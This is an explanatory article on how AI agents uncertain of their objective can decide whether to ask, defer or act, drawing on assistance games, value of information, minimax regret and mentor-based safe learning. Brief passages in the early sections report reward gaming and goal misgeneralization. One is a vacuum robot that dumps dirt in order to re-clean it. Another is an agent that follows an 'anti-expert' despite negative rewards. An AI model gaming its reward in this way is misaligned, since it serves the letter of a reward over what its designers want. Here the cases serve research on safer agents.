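# Whether an agent unsure of its objective should ask before it acts

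## How an agent can be unsure what it is supposed to do

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, and its objective is whatever its designers or users want it to bring about. People convey objectives in ordinary language, by example, or as a reward function, a rule that scores each step or outcome so that a higher total means a better result. Objective uncertainty arises when what they convey fits more than one objective and the agent cannot tell which one they mean. For example, a household robot told to tidy a desk may not know whether the loose papers on it are rubbish. It could ask their owner, throw them away on its best guess, or stack them in a corner so that nothing is lost. Researchers in AI safety have developed arguments, and a good deal of mathematics, for each of these choices.

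Uncertainty about an objective differs from uncertainty about facts. The robot can check whether the bin is full, but it cannot learn what the owner of the papers wants by looking at them. In *If We Succeed* (2022), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell recalls that AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that a machine would be unsure of the state of the world and the effects of its actions, but still assumed that it knew its objective perfectly. That assumption may do no harm in puzzles and board games. It fails for a system that recommends medical treatments, because patients, families, doctors and insurers have preferences that the system does not know at the start.

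### Underspecified and wrongly specified objectives

An instruction can be underspecified, fitting several objectives that would call for different actions, or wrongly specified, giving one definite objective that differs from what its author wanted. King Midas made the second mistake when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and got exactly that. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) pairs the myth with a textbook example about a vacuum robot. If its designers reward the act of cleaning up dirt, the robot's best policy is to keep dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. Neither the wish nor the reward is ambiguous, and an agent that takes such a reward as the definition of its task has no reason to ask anything.

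The two faults become harder to tell apart once an agent treats its instruction as evidence about the objective. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) describes an agent that breaks furniture because its reward depends only on crossing a room quickly. That reward is complete if taken literally, and gives the furniture no value, but an agent that treats it as evidence still has to find out how much the furniture matters. Everyday requests should also be treated as evidence. Rohin Shah's summary of Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) gives the example of a request for a cup of coffee, which makes sense only if the person believes that reasonably priced coffee is sold nearby. If that belief is false, the agent should check back before it walks hundreds of miles or spends hundreds of dollars.

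### The red door

Stuart Armstrong (2020), in *If I were a well-intentioned AI... II*, works through a small case in which the ambiguity comes from training. Designers train an agent to find its way through mazes to a red door, which is the only red thing in them, and each run ends when the agent arrives. The agent then finds itself in a maze whose only door is blue and whose only red object is a window. Its training fits at least three reward functions:

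- a reward for reaching a red door;
- a reward for reaching a door of any colour;
- a reward for reaching any red object.

Every training run ended when the agent reached the object, so the agent cannot tell whether the goal is to reach the object or to stay next to it. Each of the three objectives therefore has a second version that rewards every turn spent next to the object, which makes six candidates. Armstrong considers the second versions possible but less likely.

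If nobody is available to help, the agent can ignore both red-door candidates, because no action in this maze can earn their reward. It should visit the blue door and the red window, in an order that depends on the layout and on which candidate is more probable. If the run still has not ended, the agent has either collected each one-off reward or was wrong to expect it, so only the two per-turn candidates still matter. The agent cannot stand in two places, so it should stay forever beside whichever object is more likely to give a reward each turn.

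If the agent can ask, perhaps by requesting one more training example with a different arrangement of colours, Armstrong thinks it should, even if it has to give up some reward to do so. For example, suppose 100 turns remain, each turn beside the right object earns 1, and the right object is the door with probability 0.7 and the window with probability 0.3. Standing by the door earns 70 on average, while an agent that knew the answer would earn 100, so the answer is worth up to 30. Asking is more valuable when pursuing one possible objective means failing at another. Earlier in the run, a question about the one-off rewards would have saved only some walking, because the agent could visit both objects anyway.

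The example also shows a problem with scale. A reward that accrues every turn can add up to far more than a reward given once, so an unlikely candidate reward function may dominate the plan just because its total is larger. Armstrong lists normalisation, which puts the candidate reward functions on a common scale, among the conditions for an agent to act safely on a mixture of them.

Actual trained agents behave less thoughtfully. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a line of another colour. The agents differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting weights and its practice mazes. When the line was red, most agents strongly preferred the gem, though several had no preference. When it was green,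 many went for the line and others for the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this largely to which colour channel of the image each agent happened to rely on.

These agents could make only four moves and had no way to ask questions. Most navigated as competently as before, but towards a goal that training had selected by accident. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a starker case, in which an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. When the experimenters replaced the expert in its environment with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it despite repeated negative rewards. Ambiguous training can therefore produce an agent that has settled on one reading of its goal instead of remaining uncertain, so a designer who wants the agent to keep the alternatives open has to build that in.

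### Beliefs over objectives

An agent's uncertainty about its objective is usually represented as a belief, which assigns a probability b(θ) to each candidate objective θ, with the probabilities adding up to 1. When the agent sees a person do something, it updates its belief by Bayes' rule, multiplying each b(θ) by the probability of that behaviour if θ were the true objective and then rescaling so that the total is again 1.

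*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot are building one of two block shapes. At one point, the first shape requires the next block to go at the side, while for the second shape the side and the top are equally good. The person, who wants the first shape, puts a block at the side. That move has probability 1 if the goal is the first shape and ½ if it is the second. If the robot initially gave the first shape a probability of 0.25, it now gives it 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5), or 0.4. The robot's belief has moved in the right direction, but it still favours the second shape and will build it.

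Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that if the robot initially assigns more than ⅔ probability to the second shape, a person who wants the first has no move that prevents the mistake. This happens because the robot assumes the person places blocks as if working alone. If the person chooses moves partly for what they reveal, and the robot interprets them that way, a single move can be enough to identify the right shape. The evidence a move provides about the objective therefore depends on how each party expects the other to behave, which is a reason to model the situation as a game.

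### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined that game in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning; most authors now call it an assistance game. It has two players, a human H and a robot R, and consists of the following parts:

- S, the set of possible states of the world;
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot;
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability that state s′ follows when the players take actions aᴴ and aᴿ in state s;
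- Θ, the set of candidate objectives, of which the human observes the true one, θ, and the robot does not;
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward, which both players receive;
- P₀(s₀, θ), the prior, meaning the probability of each combination of starting state and objective, which both players know;
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

At each step both players act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. The best pair of strategies maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards, Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ). The true θ determines the robot's score even when the robot does not know it, so the robot gains nothing from a confident wrong guess. The reward has no separate term for asking questions or teaching, but Russell (2017) said in conference slides that optimal play gives the robot an incentive to ask questions first and the human an incentive to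 teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so the robot need not remember how it formed that belief.

The definition is very general. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) note that θ can be any information that encodes the task, such as the tests that a piece of code should pass. They trained an assistant for a Minecraft building game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts the game to conversation by defining the reward as the value of the final result given the user's hidden intent, minus the burden on the user of reading questions, writing answers and receiving the wrong help. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and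 colleagues (2026) studied a version in which the two players interact repeatedly. They found efficient algorithms that approach 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best achievable result, and proved that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

The game formalizes three principles that Russell proposed in *Human Compatible* and restated in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The first is that the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, which the game represents with the shared reward. The second is that the machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are, which the game represents with the hidden θ. The third is that the machine's ultimate source of information about those preferences is what people do, so the robot in the game uses the human's actions as evidence.

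### When uncertainty averages out

Russell qualifies the second principle. If nothing can ever reduce the agent's uncertainty about its objective, that uncertainty makes no difference to how it should behave. An agent that maximises expected utility scores each action a by Σ b(θ) R(a; θ), its reward under each objective θ weighted by the probability b(θ) of that objective. If b will never change, this sum is a fixed number R̄(a) for each action, and an agent certain that its objective was R̄ would make the same choices.

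In a simplified version of an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Its owner wants only paperclips or only staples, but the robot doesn't know which and assigns each probability ½. Every wanted item is worth 1.

| Robot makes | Owner wants paperclips | Owner wants staples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 paperclips | 90 | 0 | 45 |
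| 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 staples | 0 | 90 | 45 |

A robot that is unsure whether its owner wants paperclips or staples, and cannot learn more, should make 50 of each. Its uncertainty affects this choice, since a robot certain that its owner wanted paperclips would make 90 of them. But a robot certain that its owner valued every paperclip and every staple at ½ would also make 50 of each. Nobody could tell these two robots apart by what they make, and neither has a reason to consult a human.

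Now suppose the owner is close enough to ask. The robot can follow either answer and earn 90, so asking is better than acting at once if the question reduces that result by less than 40. The averaged objective cannot reproduce this behaviour, because a robot certain that each item is worth ½ learns nothing relevant from the answer and would give up nothing to hear it. The expected result of choosing after learning θ, Σ b(θ) maxₐ R(a; θ), is at least as large as the expected result of choosing now, maxₐ Σ b(θ) R(a; θ). The difference is the value of information, calculated here for a fully reliable answer.

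An agent can also learn about its objective by watching what the human does. In the original example, the owner's preference can lie anywhere between the two extremes, and the owner makes two items before the robot starts. If both are staples, the robot's estimate of the relative worth of paperclips falls from ½ to ⅙, and it makes 90 staples instead of the mixture. Sometimes the agent only has to wait. Turner and colleagues analyse the case in which the human will eventually reveal the objective whatever the agent does, much as a customer will eventually walk into an empty restaurant and order. Until then, the best policy balances reward under the average objective against the option value of being able to serve many possible objectives later. As the expected wait grows towards infinity, the agent can do no better than maximise reward under the average objective.

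### The possible responses

An agent that is unsure of its objective, but could still learn more, has four broad courses open to it.

An agent unsure of its objective can ask the person in charge a clarifying question, which takes some of that person's time and attention. It can go further and defer, letting that person decide whether it goes ahead, changes course or stops. It can act on the most likely reading, which in the factory yields 90 or nothing. It can take a conservative action, one that does little harm whichever objective is the true one, such as making 50 of each item. Russell expects similar "minimally invasive" behaviour from a robot that does not know what its surroundings are worth to people. Or it can do nothing, which is harmless in a stationery factory but may not be in a hospital.

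An agent can also combine these responses. A robot can stack the papers in the corner and ask about them in the evening, and if the stacking is easy to undo, asking is less urgent. Throwing the papers away can't be undone, so an answer that arrives afterwards comes too late. Which responses an agent should choose, and in what order, depends on how likely its best guess is to be wrong, how much damage a wrong guess would do, whether anyone could repair it, and how much trouble it is to ask.

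## The case for settling the objective first

Microsoft's *Disambiguate before acting*, a design pattern for AI products, advises that a system unsure what its user wants should get clarification before it acts. The guideline behind the pattern, Microsoft's *Scope services when in doubt*, gives the example of an assistant that makes phone calls and is unsure whether its user means Bill G. or Bill C. The user can answer the question in a few seconds, which can be less trouble than a call to the wrong person.

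To ask when it is unsure of its objective, a system must be able to estimate its uncertainty and list the likely interpretations. Developers also have to decide how uncertain it must be before it asks. Microsoft suggests that a sufficiently confident system should not interrupt, and that developers might switch the feature off when confidence is extremely low. It also warns against endless rounds of clarification.

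The case for asking first is much stronger when nobody can repair the mistake than when an apology is enough, as when an agent calls the wrong Bill. For irreparable mistakes, the case rests on proofs about agents that learn by trial and error.

### What happens to an agent that tries everything

An agent that receives a reward after each action could try to work out its objective alone, by trying actions and observing the rewards. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that an agent that does this thoroughly enough to be asymptotically optimal will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or unable to bring about its own destruction. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any environment a computer could simulate, it eventually does as well as possible from whatever position it is then in. They call the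 second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its power to act before it became unable to destroy itself.

The proof relies on the possibility that an action that has always gone badly will go well next time. Suppose the agent takes a risky action three times and then gives it up for good. Everything it has seen is consistent with an environment in which a fourth attempt brings the maximum reward forever. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it cannot give the action up. The same reasoning applies after any number of attempts, so the agent keeps returning to every course of action still open to it. If one of these carries a 1% chance of destruction each time, the agent has about a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 attempts. The proof assumes that no course of action in the real environment leads to near-maximal reward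 forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring.

Nobody has to build an agent with this guarantee. Cohen and colleagues point out that AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises its expected reward over all computable environments, may stop exploring once the risk outweighs the likely gain, and they consider that reasonable. But such an agent never finds out what it is missing. One of them wondered as a child whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, and it bothered him that he could not resolve the question. An adult could have told him the answer. The main attraction of asking is that an agent can learn about an action without taking it.

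Cohen and colleagues design an agent on this principle, called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose the action. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. Over time it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to 0. A mentor who could recognise every dangerous action would be more useful supervising the agent and vetoing its actions. But in complex settings, a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if an agent proposed it.

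### Avoiding catastrophe by asking a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how often an agent has to ask in order to stay safe. By catastrophe they mean any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or a crashed vehicle. Their model runs for T rounds, and each round has three steps:

1. The agent sees an input x, which describes its current situation.
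2. It chooses an action y, or it asks the mentor, who shows what the mentor would do in that situation.
3. The chosen action produces a payoff μ(x, y) between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round if none has happened before.

The agent's chance of getting through all T rounds without a catastrophe is the product of its payoffs. Suppose every payoff is 0.999. Over 1,000 rounds, the payoffs add up to 999 out of a possible 1,000, which is excellent by the usual machine learning standard of summing payoffs. But their product is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the agent will probably cause a catastrophe. To have a 99% chance of avoiding one, it would need a payoff of about 0.99999 in every round.

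The agent never sees its payoffs, because in reality people observe only whether a disaster happened, not how probable it was. It learns only from the mentor. Plaut and colleagues measure its regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. They want this difference to shrink to 0 as the number of rounds, T, grows. They also want the share of rounds in which the agent asks to shrink to 0, so that it becomes self-sufficient.

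For this to be possible, an answer about one situation has to be informative about similar ones. The model includes an assumption called local generalization. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any other situation x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations and L is a constant. In words, an agent that copies what the mentor did in a similar situation loses little safety, and it loses less the more similar the situations are.

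The first theorem shows that, even with this assumption, the worst-case regret approaches 1 for any algorithm that asks in a vanishing share of rounds. Unless the agent keeps asking at a steady rate, there are environments where it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and makes one of two actions right in each, with no pattern across sections. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and L = 1. The agent never asks a question in at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong action lowers its chance of survival by at most 1 in 20,000, and by half that on average, because the sections are narrow and local generalization limits the damage. But the agent makes about 450,000 wrong choices, and its chance of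 surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

The positive theorem applies when the mentor's behaviour follows some learnable pattern. The agent must know a class of policies, or rules for choosing actions, that includes the mentor's. The class must also satisfy one of two conditions:

- It has finite VC dimension, and the inputs are smooth. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy matching every possible combination of actions. Smooth inputs are drawn with some randomness, so that an adversary cannot pick them exactly.
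- It has finite Littlestone dimension. This is the number of mistakes that an adversary who picks the inputs exactly can force on the best possible learner.

One example is a car that should brake whenever an obstacle is nearer than some unknown cut-off distance. The class of possible braking rules has VC dimension 1, because no cut-off makes the car brake for the farther of two obstacles and not for the nearer. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can keep choosing distances closer to the cut-off. The theorem therefore covers the car if its obstacles appear with some randomness.

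Under either condition, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both go to 0. It keeps mistakes rare by using a standard learning method that weights candidate policies and lowers a policy's weight when it disagrees with the mentor. It also limits the harm from each mistake by asking whenever the situation is too far from any in which the mentor took the proposed action. Both parts are necessary, because even rare mistakes would be intolerable if one could be fatal.

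This is good support for asking before acting, but the agent doesn't have to settle its objective in full. The algorithm learns what the mentor would do without working out the payoff function, and its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. It asks each time it reaches an unfamiliar situation, rather than asking everything at the start. The guarantee is only as good as the mentor, because the standard of comparison is the mentor's own chance of avoiding catastrophe.

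### Permanent consequences and unfamiliar situations

In that first model, the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe, so it could succeed without accomplishing anything. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to an agent that must also earn reward and whose actions determine which situations it meets next. Some actions permanently close off parts of its environment, and nobody resets the agent after a mistake.

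A problem called "Heaven or Hell" illustrates the difficulty. One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which from anything it observes beforehand. An agent in Hell would count as asymptotically optimal, because every action there is equally poor. The 2025 paper uses a stricter measure, which compares the total rewards of the mentor and the agent when each is run separately from the same starting point. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret grows with every step.

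The agent avoids this with a test of familiarity. At each step, a default learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent then finds the nearest earlier situation in which it asked because of unfamiliarity and the mentor took that action. If that situation is within a distance ε of the current one, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it asks, does what the mentor does, and adds the case to its memory. A smaller ε makes the agent safer, but it asks more often. Plaut and colleagues set ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. They prove that average regret per step and the rate of asking both go to 0, under the same conditions on the mentor's policy as before.

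The number of questions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is how many numbers it takes to describe the situation. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps need about 32,000 questions when n is 1 and over 500,000 when n is 10. Real situations usually take far more than ten numbers to describe. The paper calls its bounds only barely sublinear for large n, and suggests that a stock of recorded examples could replace many of the questions.

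The algorithm also depends on measuring similarity perfectly. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry much the same risk of cancer. But if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would still treat the two as alike, and the agent would not ask. The theorem shows that safe learning by asking is possible in principle, but applying it would take a lot of engineering because detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is still an open problem.

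### How an agent can tell that it has asked enough

These agents ask a mentor what to do. An agent can instead ask about the objective itself, and it then needs a rule for when to stop asking. Probabilities for the candidate objectives would help, but often nobody has a sound basis for assigning them. Minimax regret is a decision rule that doesn't require these probabilities.

The regret of an action a under an objective θ is the difference between the best result available under θ and the result of a, or maxₐ′ R(a′; θ) − R(a; θ). This is different from regret as the shortfall against a mentor. The maximum regret of an action is its largest regret under any objective that the answers so far have not ruled out. The minimax-regret choice is the action whose maximum regret is smallest. If its maximum regret is 5, no other action would be better by more than 5, whichever remaining objective is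 true.

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) illustrates this with an assistant that has to book a flight for Alice, who says she wants the shortest one but has usually preferred cheaper ones. One reading of her preferences subtracts 9 points per hour and 1 per dollar, and the other subtracts 1 per hour and 9 per dollar. The regrets are as follows.

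| Flight | Regret if time matters most | Regret if price matters most | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | 64 | 0 | 64 |
| $2, 5 hours | 29 | 5 | 29 |
| $6, 2 hours | 6 | 38 | 38 |
| $9, 1 hour | 0 | 64 | 64 |

If the assistant doesn't ask, it should book the five-hour flight, but its regret, meaning how much worse that flight is than the best choice, could be as high as 29. Suppose the assistant will accept a regret of up to 10, and that any weights between the two extremes are possible as long as they add up to 10. It asks whether an hour matters to Alice at least as much as a dollar. If she says yes, the two-hour flight becomes the best choice, with a maximum regret of 6. If she says no, the five-hour flight remains the best choice, with a maximum regret of 5. Either way, the assistant can stop asking and book, although it still doesn't know her exact weights.

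*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) proposes letting a system ask questions until minimax regret falls to an acceptable level or further questions become too burdensome. Braziunas and Boutilier tested this approach with simulated users on a car-rental problem with about 61 billion possible configurations. Most of their methods for choosing questions cut minimax regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0. They conclude that a system usually doesn't need to learn a user's preferences completely to make the best decision.

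*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applied minimax regret to agents that act over many steps and compared it with maximin, an older cautious rule that chooses the action whose worst possible result is best. Suppose one action yields 10 under either of two objectives, while another yields 9 under the first and 90 under the second. Maximin picks the first action because its worst result is better by 1. Minimax regret picks the second because it can fall short of the better action by at most 1, while the first can fall short by 80.

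The two rules also lead to different questions. Regan and Boutilier's agent asks whether the reward for a particular action in a particular state is at least some number, and each answer halves the range of possible values. It concentrates on rewards that have wide ranges and affect either its current plan or the rival plan that could outperform it by the most. In small random problems with 50 unknown rewards, fewer than 100 questions on average brought minimax regret to zero, which proved the agent's plan optimal even though about two-thirds of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained.

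In a more realistic problem, the agent had to divide computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action. The minimax-regret agent's questions covered 12% of these combinations, and its regret was almost zero after 200 questions. The maximin agent's questions covered 68% of them, and it found worse policies. The minimax-regret agent also did better by maximin's measure, except at the very start. Simulated users answered all the questions without error. People are less consistent, so an agent would probably need to ask them more questions.

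Minimax regret has limits even with perfect answers. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) note in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* that it gives no advance limit on how many questions an agent will need to reach a given tolerance. A guarantee for one set of options also does not generally carry over to another, so Alice's assistant may have to ask again if an airline adds a flight.

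One heart-transplant project comes closer to settling an objective in full before acting on it. Researchers asked people to compare possible results of an allocation system, such as different balances between deaths on the waiting list and survival after surgery. About 40 questions per person were enough to estimate how much weight each person gave to each goal. The researchers averaged these weights and computed an allocation policy, which achieved 95% of what was possible with hindsight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. Asking first suits this problem well because there are few goals, a policy lasts for years, and a transplant can't be reversed.

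It also relied on a strong assumption, that each person's overall judgement is a weighted sum of the separate goals. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if preferences can take any form in which more of a good thing is never worse, the number of questions needed to find the best outcome for just two people can grow exponentially with the number of goals. No realistic number of questions would settle an objective as broad as "what the owner of this house wants".

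### The wall and the cake

Krasheninnikov and colleagues make the corresponding practical objection to an agent learning its reward function before acting on it. People would be unhappy with a household robot that had to learn how they want their walls painted before it would bake a cake. A general-purpose robot's objective covers every room and every future request. If it has to settle all of that first, it will never start, and its owner will stop answering questions long before it has asked them all.

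This objection is decisive against settling the whole objective in advance, but it has much less force against the narrower rule of settling only what the next irreversible step depends on. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want an agent that starts on ambitious plans while still unsure of its objective, pauses when an action would destroy option value, and then gets more information. They implement the pause with a penalty on actions that reduce what the agent could later achieve. They also speculate that future methods will have to make questions relevant and timely, so that a robot does not ask about paint while it is baking.

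The baking robot can take out the bowls and heat the oven without asking anything. Before it mixes nuts into the batter, it should know whether anyone who will eat the cake is allergic to them. It doesn't need to know what colour the kitchen should be until somebody wants it painted. Similarly, Alice's assistant can search for flights and compare them freely, and needs her answer only before it buys a non-refundable ticket.

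Two algorithms put a similar rule into practice without trying to learn everything the user values. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh consider an agent that may change only the features of its surroundings that its user has explicitly permitted it to change. It uses minimax regret to choose which other features to ask about. Their later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers cases where the agent cannot complete its task using only side effects it knows to be safe. The agent then asks about as few other side effects as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

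The narrower rule is still hard to follow. The agent has to recognise an irreversible step before taking it, and know which part of the objective that step depends on. A robot that doesn't know about nut allergies will see no reason to pause. Pausing must also be safe, and someone must be there to answer. A robot that stops to ask a question while the cake is in the oven may burn it, and one that will spend the afternoon alone in the kitchen should ask about nuts before its owner leaves. The agent should therefore ask at the start about irreversible steps that it can foresee and may not be able to ask about later.

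Many mistakes do some harm but can be fixed. If the robot bakes a lemon cake when its owner wanted chocolate, it can bake another with some more flour and another hour. The fact that other errors are irreparable is no reason to ask before a step like this, so the agent has to weigh the value of the information against the owner's trouble in answering.

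## Asking only when the answer is worth the interruption

On another view, asking is one action among several, and the agent asks only when it expects the answer to be worth more than the trouble of asking. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, includes this comparison in his account of an aligned AI, which he defines as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. Christiano still counts the assistant as aligned because it was trying to do what the operator wanted. Such an assistant would decide whether to ask about the fruit by estimating how much the choice matters to the operator, how likely its current guess is to be right, and how annoying the question would be.

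The assistant can be wrong about any of these. For example, it may not understand when it is acceptable to interrupt, and so stay quiet when it should have asked. Christiano treats this as a failure of knowledge rather than motive. It can still be harmful, because how much a choice matters depends on the objective the assistant is unsure about.

### What an answer is worth

The mathematics of this comparison comes from statistics and business decisions, such as whether a firm should pay for a sample before it commits itself. Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), made the value of information part of a general theory of such choices, and Ronald Howard published a paper on it in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to AI agents that take requests from users. An agent that acts at once can expect

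V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) U(θ, a),

where b is its belief about the objective, as before, and U(θ, a) is the utility of action a under objective θ. If the agent asks question q and hears answer y, its belief changes from b to bʸ, and it can then expect V(bʸ). For any answer, fully reliable or not, the value of information is the average of V(bʸ) over the possible answers, minus V(b):

VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q) V(bʸ) − V(b).

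The sum runs over the answers y, each weighted by its probability. Let c be the time and effort the question takes from the user, measured in the same units as VoI(q). The agent should ask when VoI(q) is greater than c. It then repeats the calculation with its new belief, and acts once no question has a VoI greater than its c.

Suppose an assistant has a confidential message to send to one of two people called Bill. Sending it to the right one is worth 10, sending it to the wrong one is worth −100, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant is 80% sure which Bill its user means, sending is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100, or −12 on average, so without asking the user it should do nothing. A reliable answer would let it send the message to the right Bill, so the answer is worth 10.

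Now suppose the assistant can also leave an unsent draft for the user to check later, and that this is worth 7 whichever Bill is right. The answer would raise the result only from 7 to 10, so it is worth 3. If the assistant is 99% sure, sending at once is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100, or 8.9. That is better than leaving a draft, so the answer is worth only 1.1.

| Assistant's situation | Best choice without asking | Result without asking | Result after asking | Value of the answer |
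|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% sure, no draft possible | Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 80% sure, draft worth 7 | Leave a draft | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| 99% sure, with or without a draft | Send | 8.9 | 10 | 1.1 |

If the penalty for interrupting the user is 4, the assistant that is 80% sure should leave a draft when it can and ask when it can't. It is equally uncertain in both cases, but it has less reason to ask when it has a safe fallback, because the user's answer would improve the outcome less.

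The option of doing nothing also limits how much higher stakes can add to the value of asking. If the wrong Bill were a competitor and the penalty for the mistake were 10,000, an assistant that was 99% sure would not send the message, because sending it would be worth about −90. The answer would then be worth 10 instead of 1.1, but no penalty could raise it above 10 while doing nothing remains harmless. If the assistant had to send the message to somebody, the answer would be worth 22 at 80% confidence and the original penalty, the difference between 10 and −12. Questions are therefore most valuable when mistakes are serious and the agent has no safe way to hold back.

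The formula also covers answers that may be wrong. Suppose the user misreads the question 5% of the time, and the assistant starts out 80% sure that the right person is Bill G. If the user names Bill G., the assistant's confidence rises to almost 99% and it should send. If the user names Bill C., the assistant becomes only 83% sure of Bill C. and should do nothing, since sending is worthwhile only above about 91%. The answer is worth 6.6 on average, compared with 10 if the user never misread the question.

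An agent that looks only one question ahead can ask too little. Suppose the assistant has no idea which Bill is the right one, and can ask two colleagues who are each independently right 85% of the time. One colleague's answer would leave it 85% sure, which is not sure enough to send, so that answer alone is worth nothing. But if it asks both, they will agree about 75% of the time, and it will then be 97% sure. The two answers together are worth about 5. The method that Dong and colleagues propose looks one question ahead, as most practical methods must, so it would not ask the first colleague.

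### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal agent

In all these cases, the value of information was zero or more before subtracting the downsides of asking. *The Value of Knowledge*, by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, presents a proof that this always holds for an ideal agent. I. J. Good published the proof in 1967. L. J. Savage had proved a version in the 1950s, and Frank Ramsey had sketched one in two manuscript pages in the 1920s.

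The quantity g(y, a) is the contribution of answer y to the agent's expected utility if it responds with action a. An agent that decides now must choose one action for all answers, so the best it can expect is maxₐ Σ g(y, a). An agent that waits for the answer can choose a different action for each one, so it can expect Σ maxₐ g(y, a). The second figure cannot be smaller, because the agent that waits could ignore the answer and do what it would have done without it. It is larger if some answer with positive probability would make another action better than that original choice. These are expected values, so a particular answer can still mislead an agent that was right to ask.

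The proof assumes that asking the question doesn't change the available actions or their payoffs. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. He lights it early to check, so he knows it was dry but can no longer use it. Asking a person a question can also change the options. An assistant that asks its user whether she would like a surprise party can no longer give her one. If a question takes ten minutes to answer and the chance to act passes in five, an assistant that waits for the answer loses the chance.

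Asking can also expand what an agent is allowed to do. In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of AI systems that take the initiative, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent must verify permission and not infer it from the user's behaviour. They treat permission as a hard limit because a large enough expected benefit could outweigh any penalty for acting without it. An assistant that is 99.9% sure its user would agree to a bank transfer would learn almost nothing by asking, but it may still have to ask because only the user's agreement makes the transfer allowable. A calculation that counted only the value of the information would leave out the main reason for asking.

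Other assumptions concern the agent. It must be certain that it will update its beliefs properly and then choose the best action. Skyrms gives the example of a compulsive loser who understands new evidence perfectly and then picks the worst available option. This person would do better to choose without the evidence. The agent must also be able to trust its later beliefs. Ulysses expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are safe, but he already knows that the song is no evidence of their safety, so he is right to avoid hearing it. An agent that expects somebody to manipulate the answers to its questions is in a similar position.

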